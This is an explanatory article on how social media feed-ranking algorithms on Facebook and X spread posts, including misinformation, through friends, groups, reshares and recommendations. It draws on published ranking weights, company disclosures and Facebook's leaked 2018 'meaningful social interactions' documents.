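# How Feed-Ranking Algorithms Spread Content to Ordinary Users Through Friends and Family

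## How posts reach people who did not look for them

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, X or TikTok shows its users. A feed-ranking algorithm chooses which posts appear and in what order, based mainly on how likely it predicts the user is to like, comment on, share or linger over each one. Researchers and legislators have argued for years about whether this ranking spreads falsehoods and hostility further than they would otherwise go. A common version of this claim is that such material spreads through friends and family rather than through technically skilled users. Knowing how posts reach people who never looked for them helps to test that claim.

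### One post, several routes

In an invented example, a man who runs a Facebook Page (a public profile for a business, news outlet or public figure) about his town posts one evening that the council has hidden a failed test of the drinking water. There was no failed test. Ruth, who lives in the town, has never heard of the Page and has not searched for anything about water, but she has seen the post by morning.

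Her brother Daniel follows the Page, so the post is eligible for his feed as soon as it goes up. It could have reached Ruth the same way if she had followed the Page too. Daniel reshares it, passing it on to his own audience (X calls this a repost and used to call it a retweet), and Ruth sees it under her brother's name. A diffusion tree records this chain, with the Page at the root, Daniel on one branch, and anyone who reshares from Daniel further out. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that neither Facebook nor Twitter had a reshare button at first in the 2000s. Without one, a post reached only the author's own followers.

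Daniel could also have spread the post without meaning to. Meta, Facebook's owner, says the pool of posts eligible for a feed includes older ones "with new activity", so a new comment can bring back a shared friend's post that Ruth had missed. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026), the number of her friends who liked a post also affects its ranking. Reactions have a larger role in Reels, Facebook's short videos, because the system in Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026) finds videos that a user's close friends have liked or reacted to and adds them to the candidates for that user's feed. To identify close friends, Meta trains one model on a survey that asks people whether they feel close to a given contact in real life, and another on how people respond to the bubbles themselves. Meta also found that reactions such as love or laughter lead to more comments and private shares than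 plain likes do, so a laughing reaction to a silly video may spread it further than a like would.

Posts also reach people through groups. A stranger copies the water story into the town's buy-and-sell group, which Ruth joined to find a second-hand sofa. Because she chose to join the group, Facebook counts the post as connected content, as it would a post from her brother. Posts from groups she has not joined can also appear, and one of the predictions in Meta's *Facebook Groups Feed AI system* is how likely a person is to join a group after seeing a suggested post from it.

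The post can also reach Ruth without going through anyone she knows. Facebook recommends content from accounts to which the user has no tie, and Meta's *Explaining ranking* describes a separate system that ranks it. That system starts from a portion of the platform's public posts and predicts what Ruth will do with each one. The predictions listed in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* (2026) include how long she will look at a post, whether she will share it, and whether she will take a screenshot. Ruth has lately read several posts about the town's schools, and people who read those also read about the water, which is enough for the system to recommend the post to her. Narayanan summarizes the logic as asking how similar users engaged with similar posts.

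Finally, people can pay to have a post shown to others. If the man who runs the Page buys an advertisement aimed at local parents, Ruth may see the claim even if none of her friends interact with it.

Search can also lead people to claims they were not looking for, because a platform may suggest what to search for. After the 2024 stabbings in Southport, in northern England, TikTok suggested searches that named a man as arrested, long after the name had proved false, according to Full Fact's *What the UK riots taught us about social media failure*.

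### Ranking and the chronological alternative

Ranking matters because people do not read their whole feed. Instagram reported that by 2016, when it introduced its ranked feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Facebook first gathers everything posted by a user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, then uses a lightweight model to narrow these to about 500 posts. It sorts those by a score based largely on predicted engagement, then adds recommendations and advertisements.

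Engagement here means recorded likes, comments, reshares, clicks, and viewing time. Platforms rank by it because they can measure it immediately for every post a user sees, whereas one scroll can't show whether a feed will leave the user content in a year. Narayanan calls engagement a proxy for such long-term goals, but it is a crude one. If Ruth comments angrily that the water story is false, she has engaged with it, and a model that predicts comments may treat her comment much like an enthusiastic one.

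The usual alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Facebook and X both offer one under the label "Following". Reshares still appear in it, so Ruth can see the water story if Daniel reshares it. A stranger's post can reach her only if someone she follows reshares it.

### Amplification is a ratio

Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed are hostile to some group, and 8 of every 100 would be hostile if the same people used a chronological feed. Amplification is the first share divided by the second, which here is 12/8, or 1.5. A value of 1 means ranking makes no difference, and a value below 1 means ranking shows people a smaller share of hostile posts than a chronological feed would.

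The ratio of 1.5 is easy to misread because it doesn't show how common hostile posts are. Three hostile posts in a thousand against two in a thousand also give 1.5, and hardly anyone would notice the difference in their feed. Studies also count different things. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) compared the share of users who saw at least one tweet from a given set in a group with the ranked feed and in a group with the chronological one. It reports equal shares as 0%, so 50% on its scale corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. If a feed repeatedly showed the same hostile tweets to the same few users, the share of hostile posts would rise but this measure would not change.

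Twitter could make that comparison because it had kept 1% of its users on the chronological timeline when it switched to ranking in 2016. Outside researchers need a substitute for this comparison group. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has each test account on X browse both the ranked For You feed and the Following feed, then compares how often a kind of content appears in each. The researchers note that the resulting ratio covers the whole change from one feed to the other. For You both reorders posts from followed accounts and inserts posts from strangers, and the ratio cannot separate the two effects.

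Measuring amplification requires a baseline, and in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) find no obvious one for Facebook. A chronological feed could include or exclude posts from joined groups and posts on which friends have commented, and each choice changes the amount of amplification measured. A newest-first order also favours accounts that post constantly and has no defence against spam.

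A less visible problem is that the platform partly shapes which accounts a person follows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* simulates 100 accounts whose interests come from the same distribution. For 50 rounds, the ranking gives some accounts an undeserved boost, and users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. The researchers then measure amplification against a chronological feed. When the remaining boost is small, the favoured accounts score below 1, which would normally suggest that the ranking was holding them back. Even a very large boost barely lifts them above 1, because they have already gained followers and so fill the chronological feed as well. Real audits may therefore understate a platform's effect over the years, though they can still show what its ranking adds today.

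Stray and colleagues found that some writers use the word more loosely, to mean only that a platform showed something, or that it showed something the user never asked for. Ruth's complaint, if she has one, is of the second kind. It could be fair even if posts like the water story were no more common in her ranked feed than in a chronological one.

### Counting misinformation and divisive content

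Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person who posts it knows that. Researchers have two main ways to count it across thousands or millions of posts. They can use fact-checkers' verdicts on particular claims, which Facebook also attaches to single posts as a ranking signal. Or they can rate the source and count everything from an unreliable website or account as misinformation. Several of the earlier studies reviewed in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) use the second method. For example, Edelson and colleagues found in 2021 that misinformation sources on Facebook drew disproportionate engagement for their number of followers.

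Rating sources takes little work and covers many posts, but it doesn't measure whether each post is true. It counts an unreliable site's accurate football results as misinformation and misses a respected newspaper's misleading headline. The water story may not enter the data at all, because the man who typed it has no website. This last gap is large on Facebook, where posts with a link to an outside site made up 1.1% of US Feed views in the second quarter of the year, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Researchers who rate Pages as well as websites can cover more posts, but finding "more content from low-quality sources" still doesn't show that there were more false claims. Rating claims also leaves gaps, because fact-checkers review only a small part of what circulates.

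Divisive content is harder to define, because whether a post seems hostile depends on the reader. Researchers mostly use "divisive" to mean posts that express or provoke hostility between groups, usually political ones. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected ten tweets from the ranked timeline and ten from the chronological timeline of each of 806 Twitter users. They mixed the tweets together and asked the users which were political and whether the author was expressing animosity towards the other political side. They then asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions. The two sets of labels led to broadly the same results, which is reassuring, since readers' own politics may lead them to misjudge an author and the model could not see images or linked pages.

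### Shown, engaged with, believed

What people see in their feeds, what they do, and what they think are separate outcomes, and a change in one does not necessarily change the others. People often conflate the three when arguing about feeds.

Exposure means that a post appeared in front of someone, however briefly. Facebook counts a view once a post has covered at least half the screen for a quarter of a second, according to Meta's companion guide to the *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Engagement is what the person then does with the post, and it is a poor guide to exposure. When Facebook first published figures on its most viewed posts, in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), it stressed that the content most people see is not necessarily the content with the most likes, shares and comments. Facebook had a commercial interest in making this point, since lists of the most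 engaged-with posts had embarrassed it, but the distinction holds anyway. Belief is whether the person accepts what the post says, which clicks don't measure. Ruth might scroll past the water story but believe it and buy bottled water for a month, or she might write six angry comments without believing any of it.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models Twitter with one set of parameters for what users see and another for how they respond. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Engagement fell, but the researchers detected no effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found that tweets from the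 ranked timeline made readers feel worse about their political opponents. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns attitudes after using a different feed for a while, and the second concerns reactions reported straight after reading a tweet.

### Three questions inside one claim

The claim about friends, family and technical skill has two parts that need to be examined separately, because it contrasts friendship, a route that a post can take, with technical skill, a trait of a person. Many software engineers have relatives who reshare posts. A skilled operator could also write the water story and rely on Daniel to spread it, which is roughly what the people running a deceptive network (a coordinated set of accounts that hides who runs it) hope will happen.

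Counts of views by route can show whether content spreads more through social ties or recommendations, but the result varies by platform and year. Facebook reported that 57% of views went to posts from friends and family in 2021, while Meta's figure for friends' posts in the US Feed was 20.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The categories are also less distinct than these percentages suggest, because Meta counts each view under the first category that fits, starting with recommended content. A Reel that reached someone because a friend laughed at it would probably count as a recommendation, even though that person might never have seen it without the friend.

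Millions of people like Daniel could each share a little, or a small number of very active accounts could do most of the sharing. Diffusion trees can distinguish these cases, but view counts often cannot. For example, in its lists of the most viewed posts, Meta credits every view of a reshare to the original post, so the lists don't show who reshared it.

To determine whether the people reached are less technically skilled than others, a study would have to measure skill among both people who saw the material and people who did not. Age or education could substitute for that measure only if there were evidence that it tracks skill. Whether a post came from a relative does not indicate how well its reader understands computers.

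The evidence on this includes published code, company disclosures, leaked documents, mathematical models, sharing records, surveys, and case reports on propaganda campaigns. Researchers have also audited ranked feeds by comparing them with chronological ones, and run experiments that change what real people see. Published code is of limited use by itself. When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, Narayanan noted for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the release left out the trained models and the user data, so nobody outside the company could run the system to see which tweets it would favour.

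## Published code and company disclosures: how a feed chooses posts

Twitter published parts of its ranking code on March 31, 2023. The company, now called X, published a rebuilt system in January 2026 and expanded that release in May and August. The code leaves a lot out, but it shows the order of the steps. The software gathers posts that a user might see, removes the ones it should not show, and predicts how the user would react to each of the rest. It then adds those predictions into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Meta describes similar steps for Facebook but keeps its code private.

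### Gathering and filtering candidates

In 2023 the software started with about 1,500 candidate tweets each time a user loaded the For You feed. About half came from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* Tweets from followed accounts are easy to collect because the user has already chosen the accounts. For strangers' tweets, X's overview of the 2023 code lists several methods. One component sorts accounts into communities. Another maps which users have interacted with which posts and follows those links to find candidates. For example, if Ruth and another user liked the same post, it can suggest something else that user liked. A third suggests accounts to follow and supplies posts from them. A simple statistical model called the light ranker then reduced the pool so that a much larger model had fewer tweets to score.

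The 2026 system uses a component called Thunder to find posts from followed accounts and one called Phoenix to find posts from everyone else. According to the description X (2026) published with the May code, Thunder is a store of recent posts, replies and reposts that the software can search in under a millisecond. Phoenix searches the whole platform. It uses one neural network to convert what Ruth has liked, replied to and shared into a list of numbers, and another to convert each post into a list of the same length. It then multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. The water story can become a candidate for Ruth's feed if it matches her history closely enough, even if she and its author have no friend in common.

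Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the August code then filters out duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. Labels for spam, malicious links and some sexual content can keep a post out of recommendations while leaving it visible to the author's followers. Other labels cover hateful abuse, violent images, impersonation and breaches of X's civic integrity rules. None of the labels Antipov lists covers false claims in general, so the water story would probably pass the filters.

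### Adding up the predictions

In 2023 the remaining tweets went to the heavy ranker, a neural network that took in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the tweet and past engagement. For each tweet it produced a set of probabilities, such as the chance that this user would like it and the chance that they would reply. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added the results:

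S = Σ (w × p)

Here p is the predicted probability of an action, w is the weight the company gives that action, and S is the post's score. The 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. One predicted reply therefore counted as much as 27 predicted likes.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ruth's feed has room for one more post, and there are two candidates. One is a calm post about a school concert, which she has a 0.05 chance of liking, a 0.005 chance of reposting and a 0.004 chance of replying to. The other is a provocative post about who is ruining the town, which she has a 0.02 chance of liking, a 0.01 chance of reposting and a 0.015 chance of replying to.

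Calm: (0.5 × 0.05) + (1.0 × 0.005) + (13.5 × 0.004) = 0.084

Provocative: (0.5 × 0.02) + (1.0 × 0.01) + (13.5 × 0.015) = 0.2225

The provocative post scores much higher, although Ruth is less than half as likely to like it, because replies supply 91% of its score. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* suggests that Twitter may have weighted replies heavily because writing one takes effort, which makes it a better sign of quality than a click. But an angry reply adds as much to the score as an admiring one. Because the terms are added together, enough predicted likes can also make up for a lack of replies, and the paper argues that this helps unreliable sources.

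The full 2023 list, which PostEverywhere reproduces, has an even larger weight of 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engages with. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that would have added 0.075 to a post's score, nearly as much as the calm post's total. An author who argued with critics could benefit from this as much as one who thanked admirers.

The formula also gave large negative weights to negative feedback such as "not interested" (−74) and to reports (−369). Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed these weights because they let users improve their own feeds by marking what they did not want. He said this was the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula.

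### What changed in 2026

Elon Musk, who owns X, promised on January 10, 2026 to publish the new ranking code within a week and again every four weeks. The code appeared on January 20 on GitHub, a site for sharing software, under the name of Musk's AI company xAI. X adapted the main model from xAI's Grok-1 language model. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it replaces the heavy ranker's thousands of hand-built features. The transformer learns directly from the sequence of posts a user has engaged with what predicts the next like or reply. It scores each candidate post separately, so a post's score does not depend on the other candidates.

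PPC Land (2026) counted 15 predicted actions in the January release. One was dwell, which means lingering over a post, whether or not the user does anything else. The 2023 formula did not include dwell, and Narayanan had welcomed its absence because people linger over trashy posts they would never repost. The January release left out the trained model and the weights, so readers could see that X predicted dwell but not how much weight it gave dwell.

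The May release included a small trained version of Phoenix that outsiders could run, along with code for placing advertisements and classifying posts. The transformer estimates how likely Ruth is to reply or take other actions, and the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code still combined 22 such predictions using weights that engineers had set. X's claim that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system is therefore true only of the information going into the model.

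X published those weights on August 13. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, reported that the new release was 10 to 15 times larger than what was public before. The weight on replies had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0, while the weights on likes and reposts had not changed since 2023. Counting only those three actions, the calm post now scores 0.05 and the provocative one 0.095, so the provocative post's lead is smaller than before.

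The other weights can reverse the order of the two posts. The table compares the main August weights, which Antipov lists, with those from 2023, and adds invented probabilities for each post. It leaves out clicks, photo views and ordinary shares. In 2023 a single weight of −74 covered "not interested", mutes and blocks.

| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight | Chance, calm post | Chance, provocative post |
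|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| Quote | none | 5.0 | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Send by private message | none | 5.0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Copy the link to share it | none | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Follow the author | none | 4.0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |
| Mute the author | −74 | −58.8 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
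| Block the author | −74 | −31.2 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | 0.000005 | 0.00003 |

With the August weights, the calm post scores about 0.058 and the provocative one about 0.041. With the 2023 weights in the table, the same chances give the calm post 0.064 and the provocative one 0.086, so the provocative post would have ranked higher. The order changed because X cut the weight on replies by 63% but the weight on "not interested" by only 42%, so a predicted "not interested" now offsets more predicted replies. But if the provocative post's chance of a "not interested" were 0.001 instead of 0.0015, it would rank first under the August weights too. Whether X's formula favours provocation therefore depends on how often provocative posts annoy people enough to press "not interested", which can't be determined from the weights alone.

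In X's August code, the weight for reports multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. X's engineers added a note explaining this the next day, after some readers compared the weights for reports and likes (234 and 0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would barely affect the score. According to Antipov, X also counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking.

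The software then multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs a score a third higher to match one from a followed account. It also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, and rearranges the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike. If an account has no more than 1,000 followers and its post is under a day old with few views, the software may lift the post to about the 15th or 16th place in some users' feeds. The man with the water story might get his first audience this way if he posted on X from a new account.

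These settings change over time. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, describes a release from around the end of November in which the weight on "not interested" had reached −55.72, after at least three earlier changes since August. Mick is an X user who reads the releases with the help of an AI model, so this is weaker evidence than the code itself. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same amount would leave the order of posts unchanged. The weight on a like had also risen, from 0.5 to 0.708. If the figures are right, a predicted "not interested" cancelled about 79 predicted likes at the end of November, down from about 86 in August.

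### Where friends enter the calculation

Following an account is the most obvious social tie on X, and it determines which posts Thunder supplies, but it is not the same as friendship. Someone who follows only 300 footballers and news outlets will get half a pool of "in-network" candidates without seeing a post from anyone they have met. The 2023 figure of about 50% from followed accounts is therefore weak evidence of how much people see from friends and family.

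A repost by a followed account also counts as in-network. If Daniel reposts the water story on X, it becomes a candidate for Ruth's feed because she follows him, so it can reach her even when Phoenix would not select it based on her own history. By Mick's reading, X recommends only original posts to people who don't follow the account, so For You can show strangers the original post if Phoenix selects it, but not Daniel's repost.

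Past contact between two people also affected ranking in 2023. One model, called real-graph, predicted how likely one user was to interact with another. If Ruth often replied to Daniel, the software could use those replies directly instead of inferring their closeness from his posts. Another component counted friends' actions, including how many of the accounts Ruth followed had liked posts from a given author. Likes by people she knew could therefore help a stranger's tweet even if none of them reposted it.

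Much of this stopped being a separate step when the transformer replaced the hand-built features. The transformer can still learn from Ruth's history that she replies to Daniel, without anyone writing a rule for it. X later put some explicit social information back. The May code includes mutual-follow scores, which Machine Learning At Scale identifies as Jaccard scores, meaning the number of accounts on both of two lists divided by the number on at least one. If two users' lists contain 100 different accounts in total and share 40 of them, the score is 0.4.

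Yet in July X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a boost for posts between mutuals (people who follow each other) and said that the company had "noticed this data was missing from the algo". Without it, Bier said, the replies under a post felt like a battleground full of people the poster did not recognize. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, was surprised that a platform needed to add something so basic. The announcement is also puzzling because the May code already loaded mutual-follow data. Perhaps the software loaded this data without using it to rank posts, or Bier meant a different kind.

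Mick reports that by the end of November, a predicted reply between mutuals had a weight of 20, compared with 5 for any reply in August. The calm post's 0.004 chance of a reply would then add 0.08 to its score if a mutual had written it, instead of 0.02. That alone would exceed the provocative post's three-action score, which the August discount for strangers reduces from 0.095 to 0.071. A change like this favours familiar people over unfamiliar ones, whatever they post. The water story would get the same boost as the school concert if Daniel had posted it.

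### What Meta discloses about Facebook

Facebook's connected content is a broader category than X's "in-network" posts, because it includes posts from joined groups as well as followed accounts. X scores posts from followed accounts and from strangers with the same model, then reduces the strangers' scores. In August, a stranger's post had to score a third higher before this reduction to displace one from a followed account. Meta ranks recommendations in a separate system and does not say how it balances them against connected content, so outsiders cannot work out how much better a stranger's video has to score to displace a sister's photograph.

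The labels "connected" and "recommended" describe only the user's relationship with the account that posted. They are a poor guide to whether a social tie played any part in choosing a post, because friends' likes and reactions can influence both of Meta's systems.

Meta's explanations list many of the predictions its models make, but not how much weight each one gets in the ranking. PPC Land notes that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all keep their ranking systems proprietary. Nobody outside Meta can repeat the calculation comparing calm and provocative posts for today's Facebook, although leaked documents give the point values Meta adopted in 2018.

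### How much time friends' posts take up

Posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram, according to the November 2025 ruling in *FTC v. Meta*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had accused Meta of holding an illegal monopoly over personal social networking, meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta.

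The FTC blamed the fall on Meta, arguing that the company had pushed friends' posts aside by filling its apps with recommended videos. Meta argued that users had come to prefer those videos and had moved much of their sharing with friends into private messages. These explanations are difficult to separate when a feed ranks by predicted engagement. If people watch strangers' videos for longer, the software learns to show more of them. Friends' posts then get fewer views and likes, so friends have less reason to post. Ranking can therefore strengthen a preference users already had or make Meta's own choice look like one, and time figures alone are not enough to tell which came first.

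Shares of time also don't show how many people or posts are involved. Suppose Ruth looks at ten photographs from friends for three seconds each, then watches five strangers' videos for 30 seconds each. Friends account for 30 of her 180 seconds, or about 17%, but for ten of the 15 posts she sees. She could read a false claim in a photograph's caption in those three seconds. Friends can therefore take up a small share of people's time and still put many posts in front of them.

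Meta's count of views for the second quarter of 2026 avoids this problem, and it puts the share from friends at about a fifth. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because the court's covers time across the whole app, while Meta's covers views in one part of it in a later period. Both show that most of what Americans see on Facebook does not come from friends. In 2021, by Facebook's own count of views, most of it did come from friends.

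Reshares make both numbers harder to interpret. When Daniel passes on the Page's post, it counts as a friend's post if posts are classified by who put them in Ruth's feed, but as the Page's if they are classified by who wrote them. This matters a good deal for misinformation, because people often pass on claims they did not write. The figure for friends' own posts could be low while the figure for posts that arrived through friends is much higher.

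### What the code cannot show

Twitter's 2023 code release immediately drew criticism. Fortune (2023) quoted the technologist Anil Dash calling it "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged it a heavily redacted part of the system, but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. The code did not include the scoring formula. Twitter stored the weights separately because it changed them often, and had to publish them in another file, which it had updated once by the time Narayanan wrote about it.

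Later releases filled some of these gaps. Outsiders can now run parts of the ranker, and the August code shows how X trains the full model. They still don't have the real training data, because X supplies artificial data in place of its users' records. Narayanan considers data much more important than code, so this is a serious limit. Two models with different designs usually behave more alike when trained on the same data than two models with the same design trained on different data. Outsiders who train Phoenix on artificial data can therefore learn how the calculation works, but not what X would recommend to Ruth.

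A political slant could therefore be present without appearing in any line of code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* makes this argument about the January release. It says earlier code openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model. It also claims that the model favours right-wing populists because their posts provoke so many reactions. Reading the code can't confirm or refute this, and testing it requires comparing what people see.

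Readers of the code also cannot be sure which parts are in use. Mick found a switched-off rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they drew more than seven reposts for every 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity". The rule could greatly affect divisive posts if it were turned on. Another new rule removes the credit for predicted replies from posts that fish for them. Most of its parts were active, but the public files did not include the last switch, so Mick could only guess that the rule was working. Several commenters on Slashdot objected more broadly that nobody outside X can check whether its servers run the published code.

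Even someone with complete and current settings could not tell from a post's score how many people it would reach. In 2023 Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four. Narayanan explains that their reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor. A higher score might move a tweet from 40th place to 10th in one feed and change nothing in another, where it was already first. People who see the tweet may then react to it, which changes the predictions for the next group of users. The gain in reach could be less than double or more than fourfold, and only Twitter could have measured it, by giving some users the boost and others not.

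## Facebook's internal documents on the 2018 friends-and-family change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that it predicted would prompt people to interact, especially with friends and family. It called the measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The company explained its aim publicly but did not publish the measure's weights. The weights became public in 2021 because Frances Haugen, a product manager, had secretly copied tens of thousands of internal documents before leaving the company that May, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

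The documents are valuable because Facebook's staff could follow every reshare and test changes on real users, but the public has seen only what Haugen chose to copy and journalists chose to report. Facebook complained that the documents were "cherry-picked", a phrase that ProMarket (2021) repeats with some sarcasm. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, published 37 of the files and called them "unfiltered, if fragmented", but withheld two parts of a series on MSI because they contained sensitive information. Many of the files are posts on an internal message board, where employees' opinions and disagreements can appear alongside measured results, so it matters whether a figure came from an experiment, a count or somebody's estimate.

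### Why Facebook made the change

Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. He warned publishers and businesses that their posts would reach fewer people, but said Pages whose posts started conversations between friends would lose less. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing, particularly of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

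The company also had a less publicized reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz based on the documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell during 2017, and that people had for years been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams never really worked out the cause of the declines, though they suspected professionally made video was part of it.

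Facebook later told US senators that the change had cut the time people spent on the platform by 50 million hours a day. Meta (2023) offered this as a sign that it had put people's experience first, but did not answer the senators' question about how it measured MSI. In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day, so the drop in time spent does not mean that Facebook gave up on engagement. In an internal note from 2019 obtained by CNN, MSI was also credited with raising revenue and even the time users spent looking at their News Feeds, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Perhaps people spent less time on Facebook overall but more of it in the feed, though the reports don't settle this.

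### What an interaction was worth

Staff had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give a like compared with a comment. They based the weights partly on a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that had given some people's posts a few more likes or comments to predict how much more those people would post, and factored this into the weights.

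Metz reports this scale for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment had to contain at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz give different values for event replies: five points for an ordinary one and 30 for a significant one.) Facebook then multiplied the points based on how close the two people were, using 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

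Unfriendly comments also counted, as with replies on X. A five-word insult to a stranger would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends if friends' likes counted in full. The survey had found that people cared more about who interacted with them than about how, but the type of interaction could change the points by a factor of 30, while the reported closeness values could change them by a factor of only about three.

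"Friends and family" is a loose description of what Facebook measured. According to Just Security's summary of Haugen's complaint to the US financial regulator, Facebook internally defined meaningful social interactions (MSI) as any interaction between two different users, including a reply to someone's comment on a public post, so an argument between two strangers under a news story counted.

Facebook used the points to measure its own success by counting past interactions, and to rank posts by predicted interactions. In work for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan pieced together the ranking formula from the documents. It is the same kind of weighted sum as X's, but it also adjusts for how close the user is to the person posting. Narayanan points out that a system built purely for engagement would not need this adjustment, because the model could learn whose posts Ruth responds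 to. He interprets the adjustment as a deliberate attempt to favour friends, even if that somewhat reduced short-term engagement. This interpretation at least partly supports Facebook's account of its motives.

### Credit for reshares that had not happened yet

When deciding whether to show Daniel the water story, Facebook's new ranking system predicted how he would respond to it. It also predicted how much people would comment on the post or share it as it passed down the chain of reshares, and added credit for that to the post's score in Daniel's feed. Staff called this second prediction "downstream MSI".

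The press reports do not include the exact formula, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose Daniel's own likely responses are worth 0.4 points for the school concert post and 0.3 for the water story. He has a 1% chance of resharing the concert post, and his reshare would lead to about 10 points of interactions among the people it reached. He has a 5% chance of resharing the water story, and that reshare would lead to about 40 points.

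Concert: 0.4 + (0.01 × 10) = 0.5

Water story: 0.3 + (0.05 × 40) = 2.3

The concert post would rank first if only Daniel's own responses counted. With the downstream credit, the water story scores more than four times as much, although nobody has reshared it yet. Ranking it higher makes Daniel more likely to notice it and pass it on, which helps the prediction come true. He sees the story partly because of what Ruth and others are likely to do with it, even though the concert would interest him more.

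### Long chains as a warning sign

Facebook's researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Another leaked study, first reported by Kantrowitz (2021) in *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook’s Own Research*, looked at how misinformation varied with the length of the reshare chain. According to the passages that Social Media Today quotes, a post that someone saw through a share of a share was four times as likely to be misinformation as a typical photo or link. After a few more shares, it was five to ten times as likely. In India, deep reshares were 20 times as likely to be misinformation.

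Like amplification ratios, these multiples don't measure how common misinformation was. The study also found that 38% of views of false link posts and 65% of views of false photos came after two reshares, compared with about 20% for content from Pages in general. Long chains therefore accounted for most views of false photos, but limiting them would not have affected most views of false links, which happened closer to the source.

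The study also does not separate the effect of ranking from human choice. A false story may travel far because it is startling, and would do so to some extent in a chronological feed too. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested a separate question, whether removing reshares changes people's beliefs (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, 2023).

Staff sometimes meant different things by a "deep" reshare. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting reshares where the viewer was neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. By that definition, the water story is a deep reshare when Ruth sees it from Daniel, because she doesn't follow the Page that posted it. If a deep reshare means a share of a share, the story becomes one only when somebody reshares Daniel's copy.

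A deep reshare reaches people through a friend but usually starts with someone they don't know. This distinction matters because, according to one internal memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. Hagey and Horwitz write that the emphasis on reshares and comments outweighed these benefits. Favouring close friends seems to have improved what people saw, but Facebook at the same time rewarded whatever friends were likely to pass on, which made it worse.

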